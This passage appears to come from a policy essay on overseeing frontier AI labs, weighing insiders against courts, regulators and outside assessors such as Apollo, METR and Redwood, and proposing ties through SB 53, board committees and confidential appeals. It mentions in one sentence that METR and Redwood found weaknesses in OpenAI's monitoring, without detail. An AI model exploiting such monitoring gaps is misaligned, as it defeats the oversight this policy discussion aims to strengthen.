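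One argument for relying on insiders is that outsiders are slow and badly informed. It took more than two years of litigation to establish that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI expects its staff to judge a serious alarm within about an hour, which no court or ministry can do. METR and Redwood found the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring only because the company gave them access. A rule written without such knowledge may require the wrong test, and a lab may then spend its effort passing it.

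Insiders are better placed to decide whether to stop a particular run, while outsiders are better placed to make sure that somebody has the authority to stop it, that the evidence survives, and that a lab can't quietly abandon the rule when following it becomes expensive. Most useful reforms would connect the two groups. SB 53 already does this in a small way by requiring labs to send employees' anonymous reports to their directors. Lawmakers could go further and set minimum commitments for every framework, so that a lab can't protect itself by writing a vague one.

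Assessors could help a board as much as the public. If Apollo gave its full report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee before managers removed anything, Kolter and Christiano could compare it with the managers' account of the evidence. The committee could also rule on Apollo's requests for access within a few days, since it has a right to information from the company and no launch date to protect. If it refused, a law could let the assessor appeal to a regulator in confidence, which would protect OpenAI's secrets better than a dispute on social media.

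The regulator would need people who can tell whether a refusal is reasonable or just convenient. Few people can, and most of them already work for the labs or for the organisations that assess the labs.
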